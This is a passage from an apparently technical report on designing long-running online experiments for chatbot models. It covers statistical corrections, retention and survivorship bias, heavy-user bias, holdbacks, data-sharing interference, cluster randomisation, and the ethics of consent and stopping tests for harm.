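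Whether a result counts as significant can depend on how the analysis corrects for multiple tests. *SERM* reports p-values of 0.0001 for negative feedback, 0.0023 for reworded queries, 0.0015 for reworded queries among unusual searches, and 0.0278 for retention. With four tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so the retention result fails. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05. All four results pass under this method. The retention gain is therefore plausible, particularly as the other metrics also improved, but it has the weakest evidence of the four.

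A company can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by choosing one outcome and one date before the test, such as 90-day retention, and using the other results only to suggest questions for the next test. It doesn't need to correct for having several safety limits if a candidate must pass all of them, because extra limits give the candidate no extra chances of approval. Requiring stronger evidence of each harm because there are more harms to check would make each one easier to miss.

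### The best of several candidates

A company that launches the best of several candidates has to allow for the winner's curse, as Slingshot did with its retention gains.

Suppose five candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. Measured in standard errors, the average of the largest error is

∫ z × 5φ(z)Φ(z)⁴ dz ≈ 1.16

where φ and Φ now stand for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For two candidates the figure is 0.56, and for ten it is 1.54. With 100,000 users per arm and true retention of 40.0%, each arm's measured retention has a standard error of 0.155 points. The best of the five will therefore show about 40.18% on average, a gain of 0.18 points that doesn't exist. The error is smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting the figures in their paper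 *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move apart.

Launching only candidates with significant results also inflates their estimated gains, even when only one candidate is tested. In a test with 100,000 users per arm, an estimated gain has to exceed 0.43 points to be significant. If the true gain is 0.4 points, every significant estimate is too high, and their average is 0.59. With 400,000 users per arm, the average is 0.41. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern at Meta, where the bias grows with the noise and the launch threshold and shrinks as the true effect grows. Stopping a test early because the result looks good inflates the estimate for the same reason.

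The right correction depends on what the company wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in predicting how the chosen option will perform from the loss caused by choosing the wrong one. Suppose candidates A and B have true retention of 40.4% and 40.3%, but B measures 40.6% and wins. The company overestimates B by 0.3 percentage points but loses only 0.1 by not choosing A. In the paper's simulations, picking the option with the highest result worked well. Predicting the winner's performance was harder, and no method was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly, while cross-fitting had the least bias when they were similar, as successive versions of a model often are. Cross-fitting picks the winner with half the users, measures it with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.

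Another option is to shrink each estimate, as Slingshot did. Mudd and colleagues shrink estimates towards zero, and in the basic form of their method the corrected estimate is

τ̂ × v / (v + s²)

where v is the variance of true effects in past experiments. If past effects had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, an estimate of 0.4 would shrink to 0.18 with 100,000 users per arm and to 0.31 with 400,000. Meta's version shrinks unusually large estimates less, so that it doesn't hide a real breakthrough. Either version can mislead if the new model differs greatly from the ones behind the past experiments.

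A simpler solution is for the company to choose the winner with a short test, then reassign users at random and start a new long test of that candidate alone. The luck that helped the candidate win won't carry over to the new estimate.

### More precision from the same users

Much of the variation in an outcome reflects differences between people that existed before the test. A company can remove some of it with a method called CUPED. If X is a user's activity before the test and Y is the outcome, the company analyses

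Y* = Y − θ(X − X̄)

where X̄ is the average of X over all users and θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. If the treatment arm happened to get more heavy users, the adjustment removes their head start. The candidate can't have influenced what people did before the test, so the adjustment doesn't remove any of its effect.

The variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. With a correlation of 0.7, the company needs 51% as many users, or about 122,000 per arm instead of 240,000. The method does little to help measure rare harms that past behaviour hardly predicts.

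The benefit of adjusting for earlier activity may also shrink over a long test. Someone's activity in June predicts their activity in July better than in September. If the correlation between earlier and later activity falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the company needs 84% as many users as it would without the adjustment, instead of 51%. People who join during the test have no earlier activity to adjust for. If they make up 40% of users and vary as much as everyone else, the figure rises to about 90%. The correlation need not fall, though, because a person's total activity over three months can be easier to predict than their activity on one day.

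Companies also reduce variance by capping extreme values, for instance by counting anyone who sends more than 200 messages a day as sending 200. Capping makes averages more stable but hides changes among the heaviest users, whom a developer may most need to watch.

A larger reduction in sample size is possible when a candidate affects only some people. For example, if a candidate differs from the current model only on coding questions, which 10% of users ask, and raises those users' retention by 0.4 points, the effect across all users is 0.04 points. Detecting that effect takes 24 million users per arm. If the company analyses only people who ask a coding question, it needs 240,000 of them per arm, which means enrolling 2.4 million users per arm. Larsen and colleagues call this a triggered analysis. It usually includes everything a person does from their first coding question onwards, in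 both arms. Analysing only the coding sessions would miss people who got a bad answer and stopped using the chatbot for other tasks, which could be a large part of the effect over several months.

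## Users who leave, change identity or never enter the test

Over several months, people delete cookies, open second accounts and stop using the product, while new people arrive. The groups being compared are then no longer the ones the company randomised. Adding users makes the estimate more precise but doesn't fix this problem. According to *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, these shifts in the groups can account for more of a long test's result than the change being tested.

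### One person, several identities

Websites that don't ask people to sign in usually recognise them by a cookie, a small file in the browser. Someone who deletes the cookie looks like a new user on the next visit and, in a test with two equal arms, has a 50% chance of landing in the other one. Someone who uses several devices can also end up in both arms. If they have three devices with a separate cookie on each, the chance that all three are in the same arm is 25%.

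These mix-ups usually make the measured effect too small. Suppose people who use a candidate for three months learn to send 0.4 fewer messages a day, but half of all users delete their cookies just before the company measures this. Those users are assigned to new arms unrelated to their old ones, so on average they show no learned difference between arms, and the company measures −0.2 instead of −0.4.

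The loss can be larger in advertising. Facebook recognises the same person on different devices, so Facebook (2016) could use real advertising tests to simulate what an advertiser relying on cookies would have found. The cookie-based tests understated the true effect by a factor of about three and needed two to three times as many people to reach the same statistical power. The loss would probably be smaller for a chatbot, because people often see an advertisement on one device and buy on another, whereas a chatbot's reply has most of its effect on the device where the person reads it.

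Microsoft advises its teams to use cookies only for short experiments. The company also backs up and restores cookies, but Dmitriev (2016), lead author of the *Pitfalls* paper, says in his talk *A/B Testing at Scale* that this solves only part of the problem. He also says that Bing saw little or no change in effects over several long-term experiments. Unstable identities pull learned effects towards zero, so Bing's results are weaker evidence that effects are stable than they appear, although Google did find learned effects using cookies.

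A chatbot company that assigns people by account avoids most of this, because people keep the same model when they clear their browser or switch to their phone. But someone with a work account and a personal one can still be in both arms, and a family sharing a login counts as one user. Someone who closes an account and later opens another counts as one user leaving and another joining. If the candidate comes with tighter usage limits, some people may open second accounts to get around them, and the company would see more users who each do less.

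### How many subscribers remain after a year

AI subscribers leave quickly, even though they have accounts. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analysed card payments by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% depending on the provider, lower than for many other subscription products. At these rates, a year-long test that started with 100,000 subscribers per arm would end with between 20,000 and 45,000 in each.

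A report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), puts OpenAI's retention at 77% one month after the first payment and about 45% after a year. Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70% of their subscribers for a year. Roughly two-fifths of the subscribers OpenAI loses over the year leave in the first month, so even a 30-day test of new subscribers has to account for them.

These figures overstate how many people a chatbot test would lose, because someone who cancels a subscription can keep using the free version under the same account. Retention may also be improving. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that subscriptions are "getting stickier", based on data from PNC Bank.

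Egan and colleagues also found that switching between providers rises around major model releases. A rival's release in the middle of a test would affect both arms, but different kinds of users might leave each one. If the rival's model is good at programming and the candidate is better at it than the current model, more programmers will leave the control arm. Retaining them should count in the candidate's favor, but the size of its advantage then depends partly on what a competitor released that month.

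Some users leave only partially. In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), the attorney Jonathan Gropper describes advanced users who keep several subscriptions and choose between them by task. Such a user could move most of their work to a rival and still count as retained. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services is common but has become less common as models have improved.

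### Averages that rise because people left

When a candidate drives away its least active users, average activity among those who remain goes up, an effect called survivorship bias. Suppose each arm has 500 heavy users, who are active 20 days a month, and 500 light users, who are active 4 days. The candidate drives away 200 of the light users and changes nothing for anyone else.

| | Control arm | Candidate's arm |
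|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People remaining | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total active days | 12,000 | 11,200 |
| Active days per remaining user | 12 | 14 |
| Active days per assigned user | 12 | 11.2 |

A company that looks only at remaining users sees a 17% gain, but the candidate's actual effect is the 7% loss measured across everyone the company assigned. The gain comes from comparing 1,000 people with a different mix of 800, and nobody in the candidate's arm uses the chatbot more than before.

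Any measure that counts only active users can have this problem, including Meta's engagement depth. The size of the error depends on the period measured. Over a whole test, someone who tries the candidate once and leaves still counts, and their small total lowers the average. If the company calculates depth separately for the third month, the figure leaves out everyone who left earlier. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* gives a similar example, in which an analyst looks only at people who used a website during the last half of a test.

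Measures of quality have the same weakness. The average reply rating rises when dissatisfied people stop using the chatbot, and the share of active users who show signs of distress falls when distressed people leave.

Even if both arms lose the same kinds of people, the result applies only to those who stayed. Dmitriev notes that users who remain until the end of a long experiment differ greatly from the average user. A company can't learn how a model affects people who try a chatbot for a month by studying those who have used it for a year.

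### Keeping everyone in the comparison

The basic remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the arm the company assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. Someone who leaves has zero active days from then on, and someone who switches back to the old model still counts in the candidate's arm. The analysis measures the effect of offering people the candidate, which may be smaller than the effect of using it, but the offer is what the company controls when it launches a model.

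It works only if the company has a record of everyone it assigned. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2022), from Apple, describes a shopping app that tests videos on a product page. Only phones in the treatment arm have to download a configuration file first. Downloads may fail more often on weak connections, and people with those connections may also buy less. If so, counting only the phones that completed the download removes some of the customers who buy less from the treatment arm but not from the control arm, which makes the video look better than it is.

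The same could happen with a slow chatbot model. Suppose a company assigns 400,000 people to each arm but records them as participants only when the first reply appears. The candidate takes longer to answer, and 4,000 people in its arm give up before it does. If 160,000 people in each arm return after 30 days, measured retention is 160,000 / 400,000 = 40.0% in the control arm and 160,000 / 396,000 = 40.4% in the candidate's arm. This apparent gain of 0.4 points is as large as the one in the running example, even though the same number of people returned in both arms.

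Comparing the arm sizes would expose this error. For a test designed to have equal arms with n₁ and n₀ recorded users, the company calculates

z = (n₁ − n₀) / √(n₁ + n₀)

Here the result is −4,000 / √796,000 ≈ −4.5. The arms differ by only 1%, but chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests, so something has gone wrong. Wong and colleagues recommend repeating this check for sample ratio mismatch when the system assigns people, when their version loads, and when they reach the point where the versions differ. The stage where the mismatch first appears helps to locate the fault.

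A difference in how many people are still active in month three, by contrast, may be an effect of the candidate, so the company should report it as a result. In the example with heavy and light users, 20% of the candidate's arm dropped out and nobody in the control arm did. The company should also compare the pre-test activity of the users who remain in each arm, because they can differ even when the dropout rates match. In the example, light users fell from 50% to 37.5% of the candidate's arm.

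### Outcomes the company can't see

Counting people who leave as zeros makes sense for active days but not for opinions or well-being. Suppose the company asks everyone still using the chatbot whether it has made their life easier, and all of them answer. In the control arm, 600 of 1,000 (60%) say yes. In the candidate's arm, 560 of the remaining 800 (70%) say yes, an apparent gain of 10 points.

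The company doesn't know what the 200 people who left would have said, but it can calculate the lowest and highest possible results. If all of them would have said no, the candidate's share is 560 / 1,000 = 56%, a loss of 4 points. If all would have said yes, it is 760 / 1,000 = 76%, a gain of 16 points. The data are therefore consistent with any change from −4 to +16 points, before allowing for chance.

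These bounds require no assumptions about why people left, but they become very wide as more people leave. If only 45% of each arm remained after a year and both groups gave the same answers, the true effect could be anywhere from −55 to +55 percentage points. The company would learn more by contacting a random sample of those who left. If it reached 50 of the 200 and 20 of them said yes, it could estimate that 80 of the 200 would say yes. That would put the candidate's share at 64%, a gain of 4 points. Many people who have quit won't reply, though, and the bounds still have to allow for them.

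### People a short test never sees

Many tests enrol people when they first show up, so frequent users are more likely to be included. This is called activity bias or heavy-user bias. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, Microsoft, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who have a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors.

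If someone has a chance p of visiting on any day, the chance that a test of k days includes them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chatbot has equal numbers of heavy users, for whom p is 20/30, and light users, for whom it is 4/30. Suppose a new candidate raises some outcome by 1 point for heavy users and lowers it by 1 point for light users, without changing how often anyone visits. The average effect across all users is then zero.

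| Length of test | Light users included | Heavy users' share of the test | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 83% | +0.67 points |
| 7 days | 63% | 61% | +0.22 points |
| 14 days | 87% | 54% | +0.07 points |
| 30 days | 99% | 50% | +0.01 points |

The bias disappears quickly here because even light users visit about once a week. Many real products also have users who visit only a few times a year. Wang and colleagues show that with enough of these users, the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so halving it requires a test twice as long.

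They also propose a correction. If the true effect is a and the bias is about b/k, a test of k days gives h(k) = a + b/k. Combining this with the result from one day less removes the bias:

k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1) = a

To reduce noise, the method leaves out each day in turn and averages the results to get h(k − 1). In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average and the corrected one was too low by 0.002. When the simulation included a novelty effect, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. The method assumes that the candidate doesn't change how often people visit, so it's unsuitable for testing retention.

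No correction based on visitors can reveal the effect on people who never visit during the test. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of predicting long-term effects. A chatbot company can reduce the problem by assigning every existing account to a test group before the test starts, including accounts that have been inactive for months. If a better model wins some of these people back, the company will see them return. Including inactive accounts dilutes the measured effect, so the company would also want to report the result for active users separately.

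### New kinds of users

The people who use a chatbot next year may not resemble the ones in this year's test. According to CBS News, the share of US households paying for generative AI in PNC's data rose about 155% in a year, to roughly 2%. Since the share grew to about 2.55 times its earlier level, roughly 61% or more of the households paying at the end were either new or had come back after not paying a year earlier.

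New subscribers may also differ from earlier ones. Egan and colleagues found that people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay for AI as older people, and that those earning more than $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely as those earning less than $50,000. If paid AI spreads to the groups now less likely to pay, subscribers will be older and earn less on average.

Wong and colleagues describe how to reweight a result for a different population. Suppose a candidate raises retention by 0.6 points among people under 55 and has no effect on older people. If 80% of test users are under 55, the average effect is 0.48 points. If the company expects that share to fall to 60%, it can predict an effect of 0.36 points. This works only for differences the company has recorded, and only if later arrivals respond like earlier ones of the same age. The second condition may not hold, because a 60-year-old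 who subscribed in 2023 was probably more enthusiastic about technology than a 60-year-old who subscribes in 2027.

A holdback that keeps admitting new users, as Facebook's does, can measure the effect on late arrivals directly. Microsoft also checks earlier results with reverse experiments, removing a feature from a random group after launch. For a chatbot, this would mean returning some people to the old model a year later. The test would cover the people using the product at that time. As in a post-period, long-standing users might react to the switch itself, so users who had just joined would give a cleaner comparison of the two models.

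## Models that change during the test and effects that cross between groups

At Meta's pace of roughly one new social-chat model a month, about five newer models would arrive before a six-month test ended. A company can keep testing a model it has already replaced, or it can update the treatment arm every month and measure the effect of a changing treatment. Sigerson and colleagues report that the treatment changes during many long experiments. A long test also gives the two arms more time to influence each other, either through the data that trains the next model or through contact between users.

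### One version or a sequence of versions

Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating each person's outcome as a function of the whole sequence of versions they have used. Let A be the model a company had before the test, and let V1 to V6 be new versions that arrive once a month. Y(V1, V2, …, V6) is a person's outcome after six months of regular updates. The company could make several comparisons, depending on what it wants to learn.

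| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Y(V1, V1, …, V1) − Y(A, A, …, A) | What does using V1 for six months do to people? |
| Y(V1, V2, …, V6) − Y(A, A, …, A) | How much difference have six months of updates made? |
| Y(V1, V2, …, V6) − Y(A, V2, …, V6) | What difference does launching V1 now still make after later versions have replaced it? |

The company should freeze V1 if it wants to find out whether a trait such as flattery slowly harms people, because monthly updates would mix the effect of that trait with the effects of other changes. It should measure the effect of the whole sequence of updates if it wants to know whether its development programme is working.

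The decision to launch V1 for a single month depends mostly on whether its effects last after V2 replaces it. If V1 drives away 1% of users, a better V2 may not bring them back, but if V1 only irritates people, the effect may disappear as soon as V2 arrives. The company can measure this fairly easily with a post-period, by keeping a random group on A for the month, then moving everyone to V2 and comparing the two groups. It never has to run an old model for more than a month.

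### Why short-test gains do not compound

Suppose each of eight successive models beats its predecessor by 2% in a seven-day test. The total improvement depends on whether those gains last, which the seven-day results can't show. If they last, the total is 1.02⁸ = 1.17, or 17%. If half of each gain fades after the test, the total is 1.01⁸ = 1.08, or 8%. If each gain doubles, the total is 1.04⁸ = 1.37, or 37%.

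The true total could even be zero. If the eight models are equally good, but people use any new model 2% more during its first week, every test would compare a new model with a familiar one and show a 2% gain. Compounding those gains, the company would calculate a 17% improvement.

Updates can also interfere with one another. In an example from Spotify's *Holdout group*, a new onboarding flow, a new recommendation algorithm and a reorganised settings page each do well in their own tests but do worse together, because the onboarding creates expectations that the algorithm contradicts and the settings page makes preferences harder to adjust. A chatbot could have the same problem if one update encouraged people to rely on saved memories and another made the model use those memories less.

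*Overcoming the winner's curse* explains that selecting the changes with the best results also makes the sum too large. GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, reports that at Airbnb the summed gains were twice the effect measured with a holdout (another name for a holdback). After a correction for bias, the sum was still 1.3 times the holdout estimate. If those numbers are typical, selection explains most of the gap, but fading and interactions also contribute.

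### What a continuing holdback measures

A company can measure the combined effect of its updates by keeping a random group of users on the old model throughout the test. According to Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, most product teams on Facebook's core app do this in six-month cycles. They withhold updates from 1–5% of users, compare them with everyone else at the end of the six months, then give them the updates and start a new group.

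Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluations* instead describes ending the holdback period with an A/B test that gives people from the holdback all the changes at once. They have no experience with the changes, so the test measures their response to a sudden jump from the old product to the new one. The Facebook comparison also includes the effect of whatever everyone else has learned over six months. A company that did both could subtract the Spotify estimate from the Facebook one to find how much of the total effect came from experience.

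Neither version can measure the effect of a single update. If a holdback shows that retention has risen by 0.8 points after eight updates, each update might have added 0.1 points, or one might have added 1.5 while the other seven each lowered it by 0.1. The effect of a single update may also be too small to detect. In a product with 10 million users, a 2% holdback contains 200,000 people, enough to detect a change of about 0.3 points in a retention rate of 40%. That is barely enough to detect the combined effect of eight gains of 0.04 points, and too few people to detect any one of them.

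The company could start a new holdback at every release, keeping one group on V3, another on V4, and so on. Comparing the V3 and V4 groups would then give the long-run effect of moving from V3 to V4. After eight releases, the company would be running nine models. It still wouldn't know how much V4 contributes to V8, which may build on V4. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that short tests of individual refinements might help.

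*SQR* (2018), a paper on how to expand experiments gradually, observes that companies often leave long-term holdouts running and then end them without learning anything. It recommends them only when a team has a clear objective and strong reasons to expect people's responses to change over time, for instance because a feature is hard to discover. A large early effect on a major business metric can also justify one, since the company will include that effect in its financial forecasts.

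### When both arms train the next model

According to Nie and colleagues, Meta's team builds each new training set partly from recent conversations with users. Suppose half the users in a long test have a candidate that asks more clarifying questions. If the company then updates the models in both arms on data that includes those users' conversations, the control arm's next model will also ask somewhat more clarifying questions. This shrinks the difference between the arms even if the extra questions are valuable.

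When models learn during a test from data pooled across arms, one user's assignment can affect the outcomes of users in another arm, which is a form of interference. A chatbot company can avoid this during a one-week test by freezing both models. Many recommender systems retrain continuously, so most of the research concerns them. Jeunen (2023) argued in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that models that learn from pooled data undermine the conclusions people draw from A/B tests.

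Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They looked for it in a test that had randomised whole countries on a large recommender system. The treatment promoted recently published content. In control countries whose users had similar tastes to users in treated countries, people also began to watch more recent content, probably because the control algorithm had learned from treated users which new items were good. Treated countries showed almost no such pattern, so the influence ran mainly from treated to control countries. This is a before-and-after correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof.

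Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, study algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best record so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of users. In a test with shared data, the other algorithm tries the alternatives and takes the losses from those that fail, while the greedy one uses the results to pick those that succeed. The greedy algorithm then appears better, though it would do badly if the company gave it to everyone. If the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, the test still ranks the two correctly when they share data.

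One proposed check is for companies to track overall performance during a gradual release. If it falls as more users move to the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. However, because a gradual release takes time, a seasonal decline could look the same.

### Weighting or separating the data

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes to keep all the data but give each record a different weight for each model. An additional model estimates e(x), the probability that a record with features x came from the treatment arm. If p is the share of users in that arm, the weights are

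w for the treatment model = e(x) / p

w for the control model = (1 − e(x)) / (1 − p)

Suppose a video platform runs a test with two arms of 100 views each. Users in the treatment arm watch 60 long videos and 40 short ones, and users in the control arm watch 40 long and 60 short. The pooled data has 100 views of each type, which matches neither arm. A view of a long video has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment arm, which supplies 50% of all views, so its weight in training the treatment model is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. A view of a short video gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The weighted totals are 120 and 80, which restores the treatment arm's 60:40 mix while using all 200 views.

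Si simulated a platform like this, with 1.28 million users per test, and compared two settings of its ranking formula. The table shows results for the difference between the arms in the share of short videos. The last column comes from tests in which both arms had identical settings.

| How the models train | Average error | Standard deviation of estimates | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pooled data | +1.8 points | 0.2 | 4% |
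| No retraining during the test | +1.1 points | 0.1 | 6% |
| On each arm's own data | −0.3 points | 1.5 | 94% |
| On weighted data | +0.2 points | 0.4 | 45% |

Separating the data removed most of the average error but made individual results unreliable. Two models with identical settings drift apart when they learn from different users, and this drift shows up as an effect of the settings in an ordinary significance test. Weighting had the smallest average error, but it also produced too many false positives on this metric. On the two other metrics, its false positive rate was about 10%.

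Training each arm's model on separate data also creates bias when the arms are unequal in size. With only 20% of users in the treatment arm, the average error grew to −1.9 points, slightly larger than the error from pooling and in the opposite direction. The treatment model had far less data to learn from than it would have after a launch.

The bias can also arise with equal arms if one model depends more on data than the other. Suppose the current model scores 10 with all the data and 9 with half of it, while the candidate scores 10.5 with all of it and 8.5 with half. The candidate is better by 0.5, but a test that separates the data will show it losing by 0.5. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, separating the data reduced the overall bias but sometimes introduced a new error of this kind.

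Little live evidence shows which remedy works best. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tested several at Dable, a Korean advertising company. They first trained a reference model only on its own traffic, then collected two days of mixed data and trained other versions on it. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for a version trained on pooled data and 10.74 for one trained on separate data. Another version used the other model's records only where its own bid would have been at least as high, and its cost per click was 20.02. This filtered version came closest to the reference model, but the evidence for filtering is weak because the final comparison covered one advertiser for three days and the reference model's 95% interval (13.33 to 32.16) overlapped all the others.

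Weighting may help less with chatbots than with videos, because two chatbot models often have recognisable styles. It works well when both arms produce similar records, as in Si's simulation, where the additional model could barely tell them apart. If a classifier can nearly always identify which model wrote a reply, e(x) is close to 0 or 1, and weighting does about the same thing as separating the data. A company could estimate the weights from users' requests alone, which would correct for differences in what people ask but not for differences in the replies.

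### Effects that pass between people

Users in one arm can affect users in the other even when both models are frozen. Meta's social-chat product lets people create and share AI characters, so someone in the control arm may talk to a character that its author refined using the candidate model. People also share documents, code and advice that a chatbot helped produce.

Effects that cross between groups can make a test understate a benefit. Suppose having the candidate saves a worker one hour a week, and the worker saves another hour if all their colleagues have it, or half an hour if half of them do. In a test that gives the candidate to half of each workplace, its users save 1.5 hours and the others save 0.5. The test shows a gain of one hour, but launching the candidate to everyone would save each worker two.

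Competition has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and a random 50 of them use a candidate model that writes better applications. If those 50 get 7 of the jobs, their success rate is 14%, against 6% for the others, so the test shows a gain of 8 percentage points. Once everybody uses the candidate model, the success rate is 10%, the same as before the test. Online marketplaces have a similar problem. Holtz and Aral (2020) cite a study of marketing emails at eBay which found that ignoring interference made the emails' effect look about twice as large as it was.

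Some responses to a change occur only after its full launch. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format at the games platform Roblox. Tests before each of two releases found no significant effect on key metrics, but analyses afterwards found improvements. Creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the format, which few would have bothered to do for a small test. Changes to the ranking algorithm also looked better after release. Zheng and Zhao don't give the size of these improvements, and they describe the creators' response only as a plausible explanation. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be developers rewriting their instructions for a new model, or teachers expecting better essays once every student has it.

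### Randomising whole groups

A company can capture some of these effects by assigning entire workplaces, schools or regions to one arm. In the workplace example, employees with the candidate would save two hours and those without it would save none, so the test would measure the effect correctly.

The main cost is precision, because people in the same group tend to behave alike. If each group has m users and the correlation between two users in a group is ρ, the test needs

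1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many users. For workplaces of 50 people with a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is about 2, so the retention test that needed 240,000 users per arm would need 475,000. For regions of 10,000 people, a correlation of only 0.001 raises the multiplier to 11. The test would need 2.6 million users per arm, spread over 264 regions, and few companies could find that many regions with little contact between them.

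Smaller groups give more precise estimates but let more effects cross between groups. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026), from Airbnb, analyses this trade-off for teams of hosts. It also covers features that people can decline. To estimate the effect of using such a feature, it compares teams by their original assignment and divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in uptake. If an offer raises uptake by 50 percentage points and saves people an average of one hour, the estimated effect on those who adopted because of the offer is two hours. A chatbot company could use this method when employees can choose among several models, but the estimate can be misleading if people also benefit from their colleagues' choices.

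A company can test whether grouping is worthwhile by running an experiment that compares individual assignment with group assignment. Holtz, in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, describes such an experiment on Airbnb's prices, which compares assigning listings individually with assigning them in clusters. If the estimated effects differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests interference.

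Randomising by region can miss some responses to a full launch, even for a company with plenty of users. Developers and online creators serve people in many regions, so they may not adapt to a model that only some regions have. A rival may wait for the full launch before cutting its prices or releasing its own model, and no test inside one company can include a control group for that response.

### The cost of keeping an old model

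An old model takes up servers that could run the new one, and a large model needs its own hardware even if only 1% of users are on it. Engineers must also keep the rest of the product compatible with the old model. GrowthBook's *Holdout Experiments* lists this technical burden as a reason not to run a holdout.

The people in a holdback may also face more risk. Suppose a product has 10 million users and holds back 100,000 of them. Each month, the old model causes a certain harm to 1 user in 1,000, and the new one reduces the rate to 0.8 in 1,000. Over six months, the holdback would lead to about 120 extra cases. But if the new model were more harmful, the holdback could reveal a problem affecting the other 9.9 million people.

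A company that finds a serious flaw in the old model has to fix it for the holdback group too, even though this makes the comparison less clean. From then on, the test measures the effect of the other updates. Analysing the periods before and after the fix separately would at least show what changed.

Ending a test can also hurt people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, whose team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and the share of negative posts in its forum rose from 13% to 38%. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the share in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those on Replika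 and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

People who post on these forums are probably more attached than most users, and the team studied language rather than clinical diagnoses. OpenAI had announced its change in advance, but that may not be why the reaction was smaller, because Replika is designed for intimate relationships. Still, a company that keeps people on a distinctive model for six months should expect some of them to miss it. It could give them notice and let them use both models for a while.

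### Testing without telling users

Companies usually have a scientific reason not to tell people which arm they are in, since knowing could change how people judge the model and whether they stay. Companies also change their products all the time without asking permission. If it is acceptable to give an untested model to 10 million people, it seems better to give it to a random 1% of them and check the results. Fewer people are exposed, and the company learns more.

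This argument is strongest when the company has no good reason to think either version is worse. It weakens as a test gets longer, because the company learns more about which arm is better off and the participants don't. Accepting the terms of service is also poor evidence of consent to a particular risk. According to a poll that Boles cites, 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice. A change in a model's warmth or honesty could affect these people far more than a change in a button's colour.

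A reasonable compromise is to tell all users that the company runs long tests and let them opt out, without revealing which arm they are in. If people opt out before the company assigns them to arms, the comparison between arms is still fair, although the remaining users may not represent everyone. If a test deliberately makes a model more emotionally engaging, or keeps people on a version with a known safety problem, the company should also ask for explicit consent and exclude children and people who appear to be in distress. This would make the test less realistic, but users shouldn't have to bear that kind of risk without knowing about it.

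### Stopping for harm

Before a long test starts, a company should decide which harms would end it, how often to check for them, and who has the authority to stop it. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch.

In the holdback example, the old model causes about 20 extra cases a month. After t months the expected difference is roughly 2√t standard errors, so it reaches 2 after one month and 2.8 after two. If the company waited until the planned end at six months, the expected difference would be about 4.9 standard errors, but about 80 more people would have been harmed than if it had stopped after two. Checking the results repeatedly requires a stricter threshold to avoid extra false alarms, but the company can reasonably accept more false alarms when it is checking for harm. Moving people to the apparently safer model by mistake mainly loses information from the test, which is less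 serious than letting a real harm continue.

The company should act on some events without waiting for statistical results. If a conversation suggests that a model has encouraged someone to hurt themselves, the company should investigate at once and can move that person to a safer version. It should still count them in their original arm. Otherwise, each move will make the more harmful model look better.

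The company should also keep measuring both arms after it stops a test and moves everyone to the safer model. This would show how long the damage lasts without exposing anyone to more of it.

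## Multi-week trials that measure effects on people's lives and views

A chatbot company's logs record what people typed and when they came back, but not whether they became lonelier or changed their minds about a policy. To study outcomes like these, researchers recruit participants, give them a first survey, and randomly assign them to versions of a chatbot. Participants use their assigned version for several weeks and answer more surveys along the way.

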